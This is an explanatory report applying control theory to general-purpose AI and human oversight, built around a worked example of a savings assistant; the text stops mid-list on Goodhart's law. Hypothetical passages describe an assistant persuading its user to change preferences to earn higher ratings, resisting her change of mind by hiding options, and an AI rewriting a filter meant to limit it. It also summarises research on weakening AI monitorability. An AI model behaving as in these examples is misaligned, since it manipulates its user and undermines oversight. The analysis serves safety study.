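# Control-theoretic models of general-purpose AI and its interaction with people

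## What control theory studies and why it was applied to AI

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how one system can steer another by measuring it and acting on it. An early example is the governor of a steam engine, in which two metal balls spin with the shaft. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle. Power grids, aircraft and chemical plants depend on more complex versions of this arrangement.

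Since the 1940s, some researchers have also used control theory to describe thinking machines. This report is about general-purpose AI, which can take on most intellectual tasks. The term includes both the broad systems in use now and artificial general intelligence. People prompt, train, monitor and sometimes stop such a system, and its answers and actions change what those people do next. Because the people and the system influence each other, ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning is unreliable. In their control theory textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) warn that systems connected in this way often behave counterintuitively, so they have to be analysed as a whole.

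### The parts of a control system

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the air temperature, compares it with 20, and switches the heating on or off. The thermostat is the *controller*, meaning whatever sets the inputs to bring about or keep a desired condition. The room and its radiators are the *controlled system*, which engineers call the plant. The on/off signal is the *control input*, the thermometer reading is the *output* (what the controller can measure), and the 20 degrees is the *reference*. An open window is a *disturbance*, an influence on the room that the thermostat does not determine. Each reading affects whether the heating is on, which affects the next reading, so the system is a *feedback loop*, or closed loop. A heater on a timer is open loop because it runs for the same hour whether the window is open or shut.

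The *state* of a system is the information that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict its future behaviour. For the planets, this is their current positions and velocities; their past positions are not needed. For the room, the state includes the heat in the radiators and walls as well as the air temperature, because the room goes on warming after the heating switches off if the radiators are still hot. The thermometer does not measure this stored heat. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat allows for the lag by switching the heating off shortly before the air reaches the reference temperature.

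In symbols, with time running in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),  y(t) = h(x(t))

Here x is the state, u the control input, w the disturbance and y the output. The function f gives the next state, and h gives the measured output. A controller is a rule for choosing u from the reference and the measurements so far. The equations do not assume a physical system, so recent proposals can treat an AI model as a dynamical system of the same form.

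### Stability, controllability and observability

A system is *stable* if small deviations stay small or die out. A hanging pendulum is stable, but one balanced upright is not, because the slightest push makes it fall.

A system with a single number for its state shows how a controller can supply the stability that a system lacks:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Let x be the deviation from the reference, so the goal is x = 0. Without control, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44, and reaches about 6.2 after ten steps. If the controller measures x exactly and applies u(t) = −1.1x(t), then x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1.1x(t) = 0.1x(t), and the deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01.

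With a correction of strength k, which engineers call the gain, the multiplier is 1.2 − k. Deviations die out if the multiplier's absolute value is below 1, which means k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. Below that range, the correction is too weak to offset the growth, and above it, each correction overshoots by more than the last. When the state has several components, a matrix A replaces the multiplier, and deviations die out if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. Most real systems are not linear, and for them the test holds only near the resting point, so a system that recovers from a small push may still fail after a large one.

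A stable system does not necessarily settle at its reference. With a constant disturbance w, the state in the example settles at w/0.9 instead of zero. The usual fix is to make the controller respond to the accumulated error as well as the current error.

A controller can achieve only what its inputs can make the system do. The *reachable set* contains all outputs that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state. (Textbooks usually define it over states; applying h to those states gives the outputs.) *Controllability* requires that every target in a stated range be reachable from every permitted starting state. *Observability* means that the state can be worked out from the inputs and outputs over time. For example, a doctor who measures a drug only in the blood can often infer its concentration in the tissue, because the exchange between the two affects how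 the blood readings change.

Two copies of the example lack both properties, if they share one input and the sensor reports only their sum:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + u(t),  x₂(t+1) = 1.2x₂(t) + u(t),  y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the input, so the difference between the copies grows by a fifth at every step, whatever the choice of u. The difference also doesn't appear in the output. If x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at −1, the sensor always reads exactly zero, so the controller detects no error, even though the copies reach 6.2 and −6.2 after ten steps. Åström and Murray illustrate the two faults separately, with a pair of identical pendulums on one cart and a pair of identical circuits whose outputs add.

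For linear systems there is a general test. Write x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), with n numbers in the state. Starting from zero, n steps of input produce the state

Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0)

so the inputs can reach every state exactly when the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B span the whole space. In the twin system B is (1, 1) and AB is (1.2, 1.2), which point the same way. Observability has a matching test on C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, since these matrices turn the starting state into the successive outputs.

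Both tests allow inputs of any size, but real inputs have limits. If u in the single-copy example cannot exceed 1 in size, a deviation of 5 or more cannot be reduced, because growth adds at least 1 per step and the strongest correction removes only 1. Reaching a target is also easier than staying there. For example, a car can pass a given lamp post at 50 kilometres an hour, but it cannot stay there at that speed.

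### What a late measurement does

Suppose the measurement in the single-copy example arrives one step late. The controller applies u(t) = −kx(t−1), and the system follows

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1)

Trying solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives the equation z² − 1.2z + k = 0, and the size of its roots now replaces the multiplier. For k = 1.1, the gain that worked well before, the roots have size √1.1, or about 1.05, so the system swings back and forth by growing amounts. For k = 0.7, the roots have size about 0.84, so the swings fade.

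| Step | No control | k = 1.1, no delay | k = 1.1, one step late | k = 0.7, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.00 | −1.47 | −0.46 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 0.00 | 1.68 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.00 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 12.84 | 0.00 | 2.28 | −0.10 |

The problem starts at step 2, when the deviation has fallen to 0.34 but the controller is still using the old reading of 1.2. It therefore applies full force and pushes the system past its target.

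Delay thus limits how strong the correction can be, narrowing the range of workable gains from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1. It also slows the fastest possible recovery. Without delay, a gain of 1.2 removes a deviation in one step, but with delay the best gain is 0.36, which in the long run reduces the deviation to about 0.6 of its size at each step. If the system doubled at every step instead of growing by a fifth, no gain of this kind would stabilise it with the delay.

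A controller can partly solve this problem if it knows the equation and remembers its own last input. It can then calculate the system's current state and correct that, so only new disturbances go uncorrected for a step. This works only as well as the controller's model of the system, and a person watching a machine has no such model if nobody has written down how the machine works.

Even with a perfect model, delay limits how well a controller can stabilise an unstable system. According to Åström and Murray, if deviations grow in continuous time like eᵖᵗ and the delay is τ, any stabilising controller must amplify measurement errors at some frequency by a factor of at least e to the power pτ. They estimate that pτ should stay below about 0.3 even if the designer accepts a fairly thin safety margin. This means the delay should be less than about a third of the time a deviation takes to grow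 2.7-fold.

### Wiener's warning

Researchers connected feedback loops to intelligent machines early. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a new anti-aircraft cannon. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* recounts how he and his colleagues developed a science of information feedback from that work. Wiener named it cybernetics, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication in living organisms and machines together. W. Ross Ashby, who was part of the same movement, formulated the law that a controller needs enough distinct responses to handle the disturbances it faces.

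Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine yields only what people have put into it and so stays open to human correction at any time. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored possible moves by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and paused from time to time to readjust the weights to fit the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. That is a generous reading of the case. The programmer could no longer foresee the machine's moves but could still switch it off, and it could do nothing except play checkers.

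His argument about time is stronger. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but argued that they can reach that understanding long after the machine has finished the task. "Human action is a feedback action," he wrote, and it needs information as much as strength. He compared a paralysed patient with one who has ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot sense where the limbs are. Neither can stand up. In control terms, the first lacks a control input and the second lacks an output. People in charge of a fast machine may be in the second patient's position even with a working off switch, because they do not learn in time that they should use it.

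Wiener's bottle factory example adds a wrongly stated purpose. Somebody programs the factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machinery is one control loop, and it meets its reference, the production target. The owner forms a slower loop around it, comparing stock with demand and deciding whether the target still makes sense. If sales figures had come in daily, the same target would have wasted only a few days' bottles. Wiener's best-known sentence says that *if* people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they need to be certain that they gave it the goal they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He worried most about a machine trained on war games. If the rules for scoring victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might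 sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

In many control engineering applications, a machine's speed reduces danger, so speed alone does not make a machine dangerous. Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve systems that are unstable on their own and diverge too violently for anyone to manage by hand. In these cases, a well-designed fast controller keeps people alive. Wiener's worry applies when the machine handles the fast loop and only a slow human can notice that the reference is wrong. He thought the same problem arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

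He also doubted that a machine could be both highly capable and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supported this only with an analogy to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing a less intelligent Roman master.

The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* finds two gaps in Wiener's account. He diagnosed the problem but gave no systematic remedy, and he took the designer's point of view, as if the designer's purposes were innocent and everybody shared them. The essay's counterexample is a teenager with an old laptop. No machine has escaped its designer's control, but intruders spy on her because the security industry builds its tools for large organisations and not for people like her. The objection applies to control theory generally, because its equations take the reference as given and do not determine whose reference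 it should be.

Interest in the formal theory has since returned. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, too often consists of observations that do not generalise beyond particular models, and that stability and reachability analysis could supply firmer guarantees. This differs from what current safety work usually calls "AI control", which is overseeing possibly untrustworthy models so that they cannot do serious harm. *Out of Control* is a position paper illustrated with a toy linear model. It acknowledges the main obstacle to applying the theory, which is that the states governing how a model learns and represents things are high-dimensional and only partly observable.

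## Four ways to specify the controller and the controlled system

The equations of control theory do not determine which party is the controller. In a room with a thermostat, the thermostat is obviously the controller. But a person and a general-purpose AI both take measurements, make choices and act on the result, so researchers have assigned the roles in four ways: the person controls the AI, the AI controls the person's surroundings, the two act on each other, or the person controls her own affairs with the AI as one of her tools.

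One example can illustrate all four specifications. Nadia's take-home pay of £2,400 arrives on the 5th of each month, and her rent of £1,100 is due on the 1st. She gives an AI assistant access to her current and savings accounts and asks it to help her save £300 a month. The assistant reads her transactions, answers questions, sends reminders and can move money between the two accounts.

| | Nadia controls the AI | The AI controls Nadia's world | Each acts on the other | Nadia controls her own affairs |
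|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nadia | The assistant | Both | Nadia |
| Controlled system | The assistant and whatever it acts on | Her accounts, her bills, the shops and Nadia | Her finances, Nadia and the assistant together | Her finances |
| State | The conversation so far | The full record of actions and readings | Her finances, her beliefs and aims, the assistant's internal state | Her finances, commitments and habits |
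| Control input | Her messages | Transfers, reminders, advice | The actions of both | Her decisions, including what to delegate |
| Output | The part of each reply that she checks | Bank data, her messages, a reward | Whatever each party observes | Bank statements and the assistant's reports |
| Disturbance | Bank failures, price changes, chance variation in replies | Surprise bills, impulse purchases | A rent rise and, for each party, what the other does | A rent rise, the assistant's mistakes |
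| Reference | £300 saved each month | The largest possible total reward | The rent always covered | Whatever she currently wants from her money |

### The person controls the AI

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat a generative model, which produces text, images or actions, as the controlled system. The controller is the person, or the other AI, that prompts it. If n counts the exchanges between them, the equations are

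aₙ = Φ(cₙ),  cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ),  ζₙ = Γ(aₙ)

The context c holds everything in the interaction so far. The whole trained model, Φ, turns the context into an action a, such as a reply or a transfer. The controller uses a rule Γ to take a reading ζ from that action, then adds an intervention ι, usually another prompt. The interaction rule ψ combines the old context, the action, the intervention and the outside world's response into the next context.

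Suppose Nadia asks for an April budget and the first draft saves £180. She checks only that figure, so ζ₀ = 180. Her next message, ι₀, asks the assistant to cut restaurant spending, and the second draft saves £260. After one more message, the draft reaches her target of £300. The error has fallen from £120 to £40 to zero, as in an ordinary feedback loop. Without ι, the model and the world would still affect each other, but nobody would be controlling the result.

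Putting the first equation into the other two gives the general form of a controlled system:

cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, Φ(cₙ), ιₙ),  ζₙ = Γ(Φ(cₙ))

Here c is the state, ι the control input and ζ the output. The disturbance has no separate symbol. A bank failure enters through ψ, and the random sampling that language models use to choose words enters through Φ. The context is a complete state only if ψ has no memory, but Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that ψ has an internal state. For Nadia, that internal state includes a direct debit due tomorrow, which will affect the next context even if it is absent from the current one.

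An exchange is the slowest of four nested processes, each with its own time scale.

| Time scale | What happens in one step of a language model | State |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One position in the text gathers information from earlier positions | A vector for each position |
| Depth | One layer of the network processes all the positions | The activations, a matrix made of those vectors |
| Generation | The whole network runs once and adds a token, which is a word or part of one | The text so far |
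| Interaction | The model completes an action and the person or the world responds | The context |

A step at any level requires the levels below it to finish running. If Nadia's assistant has 80 layers and writes a 200-token draft budget, the network runs 200 times and completes 16,000 layer steps before she can respond to the finished draft.

Training is another loop, slower than these four, and its state is the model's weights, the numbers it learns. In their survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues apply control terms to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second model learns from people's judgements to score the first model's answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights to raise those scores. The survey identifies the first model as the system, the human feedback as the signal and the reinforcement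 learning algorithm as the controller, so people supply measurements but none of them is the controller.

Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the interaction level fundamentally harder to govern than the levels inside the model. An engineer who runs the model can read the activations between two layers and add a correction to them, which control engineers call state feedback. Nadia has only output feedback. She sends ι and receives ζ, but she cannot read or rewrite the state behind ψ, or predict how the world will respond. She can also correct an action only after the inner loops have finished, so if the action was a transfer, the money has already moved. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore want controllers at all four levels, with the person's intervention as the last safeguard.

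How well this ranking holds depends on what the assistant does. In a plain conversation, ψ only appends new text to old, as in Amo Alonso and Pavone's worked example. Nadia can scroll through the whole context, and the part she cannot predict is the model, Φ. The hidden state behind ψ becomes a serious obstacle when the assistant deals with banks, shops and other software. The engineer's advantage is also limited, because activations are huge arrays of numbers, and somebody must work out which pattern in them corresponds to, say, caution about debt before a controller can correct it.

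The engineer and Nadia may also want different things. The company behind the assistant controls the inner levels and the training, and the company's reference might be to keep Nadia subscribed. A statement that "the human" controls the AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human.

In Amo Alonso and Pavone's account, either the person or the model can be the controller. In conversation, the person tries to steer the model towards some output, but when a model drives a robot or operates software, the model steers its surroundings. Nadia's assistant can switch roles within a minute, from controlled system while it redrafts the budget to controller when it moves £300 into savings.

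### The AI controls the person's world

The most general description of an AI as controller comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, models an agent and its environment as two computing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. In the terms of control theory, the agent is the controller, the environment is the controlled system and the actions are control inputs. Each percept consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r, so that by round t the agent has the history

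hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ o₂r₂a₂ … oₜrₜ

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) describes the agent and the environment as functions of this history. The agent's policy π maps the history to an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment μ maps the history and that action to probabilities for the next percept, μ(oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

In this description Nadia is part of the environment, together with her bank, her landlord and the supermarket. The assistant observes her transactions and messages, and the reward might be a rating out of 10 that she gives each month. The assistant aims to maximise its expected total reward over its lifetime. The reward takes the place of a reference, such as a fixed target of £300, and arrives through the same channel as the measurements. If Nadia wants £300 saved, her ratings have to make that the most rewarding result.

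When the agent knows μ, it can find the best action by working backwards from the end of its life. Let V(h) be the best expected total of future rewards after history h. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σ μ(o, r | h, a) [r + V(haor)]

The sum runs over every percept that might follow action a, and haor is the history with that action and percept added. The agent averages over what the environment might do and takes the maximum over its own choices, so later actions can depend on what has happened by then. For instance, the assistant might wait to see the heating bill before moving any money.

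A complete history always qualifies as a state of the interaction because it includes everything the agent has done and perceived. So Hutter did not need to list the environment's states, or to assume that its rules stay the same or that the percepts reveal everything relevant. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no simpler summary of the past is sufficient in this general setting.

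μ is hard to learn because each history is longer than the last, so none ever occurs twice. Suppose the assistant has only 4 possible actions a day and 10 possible percepts. After 30 days there are 40³⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible histories, and the assistant has observed only one of them. It therefore cannot estimate the effect of a reminder by counting what followed earlier reminders given after the same history.

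Hutter modeled the unknown environment as a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The agent considers every program that would have produced its percepts so far, given its actions, and weights a program of l bits by 2⁻ˡ, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Hutter showed that, in any computable environment, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs.

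The result does not extend to paths the agent does not try. An assistant that has never offered Nadia a weekly allowance may keep misjudging how she would respond to one. The agent chooses by comparing all its possible futures, so accurate predictions along the path it actually takes do not guarantee the best actions.

This agent, now known as AIXI, is also uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm. A computer can approach AIXI's choice in the limit, but in general it cannot determine when it has reached that choice. Hutter also constructed a version for agents limited to time t and space l, but its computation time is of the order t·2ˡ. At l = 300 bits, enough for about 37 typed characters, 2ˡ is about 10⁹⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence,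 but notes a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

A more practical approach is to group histories using a map φ, chosen by the designer, that assigns each history to one of a manageable number of states. For Nadia's assistant, φ might keep the balance to the nearest £50, the day of the month and whether the rent has been paid. With balances from £0 to £2,400, that gives 49 × 31 × 2 = 3,038 states, few enough for the assistant to visit some of them repeatedly and learn from the results.

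The grouping can discard important information. If Nadia wrote last week that she had lost her job, φ ignores the message. Two histories with the same balance, date and rent status then have different futures, so the summary is not a state in the control-theoretic sense. Hutter proved in 2014 that a summary failing this test can still yield nearly optimal decisions if the best action and its value depend, at least approximately, only on the summary. Nadia's job loss greatly affects both, so this φ fails the weaker test as well. A designer who does not already know the best actions and their values has no simple way to check a proposed φ in advance.

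Hutter's separation of agent and environment causes a different problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes this separation as the standard cybernetic model, calls it implicitly dualistic because a real agent is inside its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains what goes wrong when the environment contains another AIXI. The agent considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. If Nadia's energy supplier set its prices with its own AIXI, her assistant would not consider the true environment, and theorems that assume it does would no longer apply.

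Hutter's agent also cannot redesign the loop it works in, whereas *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) allows for AI controllers that change their own objectives while running.

### The person and the AI act on each other

In Hutter's model Nadia's beliefs and intentions have no symbol of their own, because they are somewhere inside μ. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, write them down separately. Their joint state is

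z = [s, zᴬᴵ, zᴴ]

where s is the state of the world, zᴬᴵ is the AI's internal state and zᴴ is the human's. Each part has its own transition function:

next s = fˢ(s, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ)

next zᴬᴵ = fᴬᴵ(zᴬᴵ, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ, oᴬᴵ)

next zᴴ = fᴴ(zᴴ, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ, oᴴ)

The actions of the AI and the human, aᴬᴵ and aᴴ, appear in all three. The observations oᴬᴵ and oᴴ are what each party learns about the world from elsewhere, such as a letter from the landlord that only Nadia reads. For a chatbot, zᴬᴵ could be the network's encoding of the conversation.

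On 20 April Nadia has £1,300, with £1,100 in rent due on 1 May and no more pay until the 5th. The assistant tells her, correctly, that she has spent £200 less than usual this month. The message doesn't change s, but it changes zᴴ, because Nadia now believes she has money to spare. She buys a coat for £250, and the balance falls to £1,050, which no longer covers the rent. When the assistant next observes the account, zᴬᴵ changes too. The accurate message and the unwise purchase are linked through fᴴ, which a model of the assistant alone or the account alone would leave out.

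Neither party can see all of z. Nadia knows her own beliefs and intentions reasonably well, and she knows things about the world that the assistant doesn't, such as how much cash is in her purse. She sees the assistant's messages and transfers but not the internal state that produced them. The assistant has direct access to zᴬᴵ in that its computations use it, but it may not be able to describe that state accurately in words. It sees the part of s that appears in her bank data and has to infer zᴴ from what she writes and buys. Even a complete record of zᴬᴵ would not be enough for the company to know what Nadia believes. Bajcsy and Fisac also assume that the AI does not know the human's rule for choosing actions and generally does not know fˢ or fᴴ, although it may learn to estimate them.

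Because of this uncertainty, Bajcsy and Fisac use zᴬᴵ to implicitly encode the range of world and human states consistent with what the AI knows, instead of a single best guess. Another function gives the set of actions the human might take in each situation, and designers can make that set wide or narrow. The widest set includes Nadia emptying her account on a whim. An assistant that had to guard against this might hardly help her, since almost anything it did could precede such a withdrawal. A narrower set might exclude her knowingly spending the rent money. The assistant could then be more useful, but any guarantee would fail if she did knowingly spend it.

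Bajcsy and Fisac also divide what people want into values, which are things to improve, and needs, which are conditions that must hold at all times. Saving £300 a month is one of Nadia's values, while keeping her home is a need. They define safety as the continued satisfaction of critical needs, so the reference for their safety analysis is a set of failures to avoid. Whether a failure has actually occurred can depend on both s and zᴴ, for instance if money worries have made Nadia ill, but the assistant can respond only to the failures it infers from zᴬᴵ.

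The three transition functions treat the two parties alike, but the safety analysis is a game in which the AI tries to avoid failure while an imagined opponent picks the worst human actions in the set the designers allow. This makes the AI the controller again and Nadia's behaviour a bounded disturbance. The same equations could also be used to analyse Nadia as the controller and the assistant's messages as the disturbance.

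### The person controls her own affairs

Nadia may care less about controlling the assistant than about controlling her money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. Here the entity is Nadia, or a couple if she shares the household. The system includes her accounts, her calendar, her spending habits and the assistant. The two can overlap, since her self-discipline is also part of the system. Under this definition, she can keep control by cancelling the assistant and going back to a spreadsheet. If she stops noticing what she spends and no longer knows what to ask for, she can lose control even while the assistant obeys every instruction.

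### How the descriptions treat a change of mind

In June, when Nadia has saved £900, she tells the assistant to stop the transfers because she wants to spend the money on a trip to Lisbon. The right response depends on which of the four descriptions is used, even though her message and bank balance are the same in all of them.

If Nadia is the controller, she has chosen a new reference, and a good assistant stops the transfers. If the assistant is the controller and its designers have fixed the target at £300 a month, her message is a disturbance. Good controllers counteract disturbances, so the assistant would remind her of her earlier resolution, or leave cheap flights out of its search results, until she started saving again.

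Both labels can apply at once when loops are nested. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that "a slow loop's reference is a fast loop's disturbance". Suppose the company has added a controller at the generation level that keeps replies cautious about spending. When Nadia asks for a generous holiday budget, she sets a goal in the slower conversation loop. Unless somebody has designed the two loops to work together, the faster controller will push the wording back towards caution.

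The assistant may also have caused her change of mind, perhaps by sending her cheerful messages about city breaks throughout May. In Hutter's model, her June message is a percept, and the assistant influenced it if μ would have given it a lower probability after different actions. In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, fᴴ represents this influence by taking the assistant's actions as one of its arguments.

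*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a decision model in which the person's reward function has a parameter θ. Each action of the AI can change both θ and the state of the world. The paper concludes that when preferences can change, existing alignment techniques may systematically give an AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

A small calculation shows how this incentive can arise. As a keen saver, Nadia rates the assistant 6 out of 10 each month because £300 is hard to reach, but she would rate it 9 if she were a relaxed spender. Suppose a month of persuasion turns her into a spender but annoys her enough to lower that month's rating to 4. Over a year, an assistant that leaves her preferences alone collects 12 × 6 = 72 points, while one that persuades her collects 4 + 11 × 9 = 103. By her January standards, she might rate the later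 months only 3 each, for a total of 4 + 11 × 3 = 37. An assistant that maximises the ratings it receives will choose persuasion, even though this is the worse policy by the standards she held when she installed it.

Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control, so the trip to Lisbon could be a sign that Nadia is still in control. She would have less control if the assistant had locked the £900 into a two-year savings bond, even though that would have served her original instruction well.

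The choice of description therefore affects what designers should build. If an assistant accepts every change of mind as a new reference, nothing in its design discourages it from persuading the user, but if it resists every change, it works against the user. To avoid both problems, designers need to know which changes the assistant caused. The message log shows that Nadia's plans changed after the messages about city breaks, but not what she would have wanted without them. A trial that randomly assigned users different messages could measure the average effect on people's plans, but it could not establish whether the messages had changed Nadia's.

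## What these specifications assume

Nadia's assistant fits all four specifications because they share the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) and y(t) = h(x(t)), with a reference r for the controller to achieve. For this to describe a person and a general-purpose AI, seven things have to be true:

- A boundary separates whatever chooses u from whatever f describes.
- A state x exists that somebody can work with.
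- The outputs y measure what matters.
- The inputs u have authority over the behaviour in question.
- The reference r comes from outside the loop and stays put.
- The controlled system changes more slowly than the controller corrects it.
- The controlled system does not model the controller and respond strategically, so f does not depend on the rule for choosing u.

### A boundary between controller and controlled system

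A controller picks the best input by comparing what f would give for different values of u while everything else stays the same. This comparison makes sense only if the controller is separate from f and affects it only through u. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the main challenge to this premise, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, with button presses as input and pixels as output. He can look for the presses that score best without thinking about his own brain, because his brain isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is too small to hold an accurate model of her world. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and she can examine and alter her own parts. Any real AI is in Emmy's position, whereas Hutter's AIXI is defined as separate from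 its environment, like Alexei.

Demski and Garrabrant show how a program that reasons about itself can choose $5 over $10. The program has access to its own source code and must take one of the two amounts. It searches for a proof of the form "taking the 5 gives x, and taking the 10 gives y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing". If a proof of P existed, the program would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time, the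 program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Language models do not choose words by searching for proofs, so Nadia's assistant won't lose money in quite this way. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that wrongly dismisses an action may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. For example, an assistant convinced that her landlord never grants extensions will not ask for one. Another problem arises if the landlord uses the same model to answer tenants. Both assistants may then go through the same reasoning about how hard to bargain, and it is unclear whether Nadia's assistant controls one decision or two.

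The boundary is also less clear when people are the controllers. Chin and colleagues give the example of a teacher, whose own beliefs and dispositions are part of the teaching method. A company that lets a model write its own monitoring software has a similar problem, because the company's measurements then depend on the model it is measuring.

Every controller is part of the physical world. A thermostat, for example, gives off a little heat in the room it controls. Engineers draw the boundary between controller and system for convenience, which works when any unmodelled effects across it are small enough to treat as a disturbance. This is reasonable for a simple filter that blocks certain bank transfers, but not when an AI can rewrite the filter, because the AI can then change the controller itself. Cartesian frames and behavioural systems theory avoid this problem by not using a fixed boundary.

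### A usable state

Without a state, f is not a function, and there are no eigenvalues to check or reachable sets to compute. A language model running alone does have a state, which *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes as a window that holds the last c tokens. At each step the tokens shift one place, the oldest drops out, and the new token π(φ(x)) fills the last place, where φ is the network and π is the rule that turns its scores into a token.

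This state may be hard to use in practice. If each token can take 100,000 values and the window holds 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Tokens are also discrete, so the standard observability test for smooth nonlinear systems does not apply. An assistant with tools is even harder to describe, because its future behaviour depends on things like saved files, unanswered emails and what Nadia believes, and nobody can list them all.

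Amo Alonso and Pavone reply that engineers never fully characterised a jet engine either. They measured a few quantities that mattered and corrected those. The same can work inside a network. For a feature such as toxicity, engineers fit a vector W and a number b so that Wᵀh + b gives a toxicity reading from the activations h. When the reading goes above a limit, the controller makes the smallest change to h that brings it back:

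u = −(excess) × W / ‖W‖²

If there are two activations, W is (3, 4) and the reading is 5 above the limit, the correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which brings it back to the limit.

The controller can keep a toxicity reading below a limit without a model of the whole network, which is an advantage. But the reading is not a state, because it does not predict the next reading. Keeping it below the limit also guarantees nothing about behaviour that no sensor measures.

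### Outputs that measure what matters

A feedback loop can correct only the errors that its sensor detects. Liu and colleagues asked whether someone who reads a model's output can work out its state. A reader can do this for a deterministic model, because the state is itself a window of text. After t steps the reader knows the last t tokens in the window, and after c steps, where c is the window's length in tokens, the reader knows all of it. The result fails if the provider adds instructions that the user cannot see (a system prompt), because several different states can then produce the same visible text.

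Even a reader who has every token may not know what the model is trying to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies this broader problem, which it calls monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the AI is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. This is close to observability, but overseers need to know only enough of the state to tell intended from unintended behaviour.

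Pre-release tests of frontier models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A toy model from Perrier shows, perhaps unintentionally, how much a single measurement can hide. Its state is the vector of a network's weights w, which training updates u and random noise ξ change at each step. Its output is one safety score:

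w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t),  y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here v is measurement noise, and the controller is assumed to know the vector c, which nobody knows for a real network. With two weights and c = (1, 1), the score is their sum. Noise acting on the weights can push one up and the other down without changing the sum, as in the twin system whose sensor always read zero. The observability test gives the same result for any larger number of weights. A is the identity matrix, so C, CA and all later rows are identical, and the controller can learn about only one direction. In the other directions the noise accumulates, and the controller's estimate drifts further and further from the true weights. Perrier's solution relies on an estimator with a steady state. With more than one weight, none exists unless all the noise on the weights acts along a single direction that affects the score.

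A controller may also measure the wrong quantity. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

- **Regressional:** The measure contains errors, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error.
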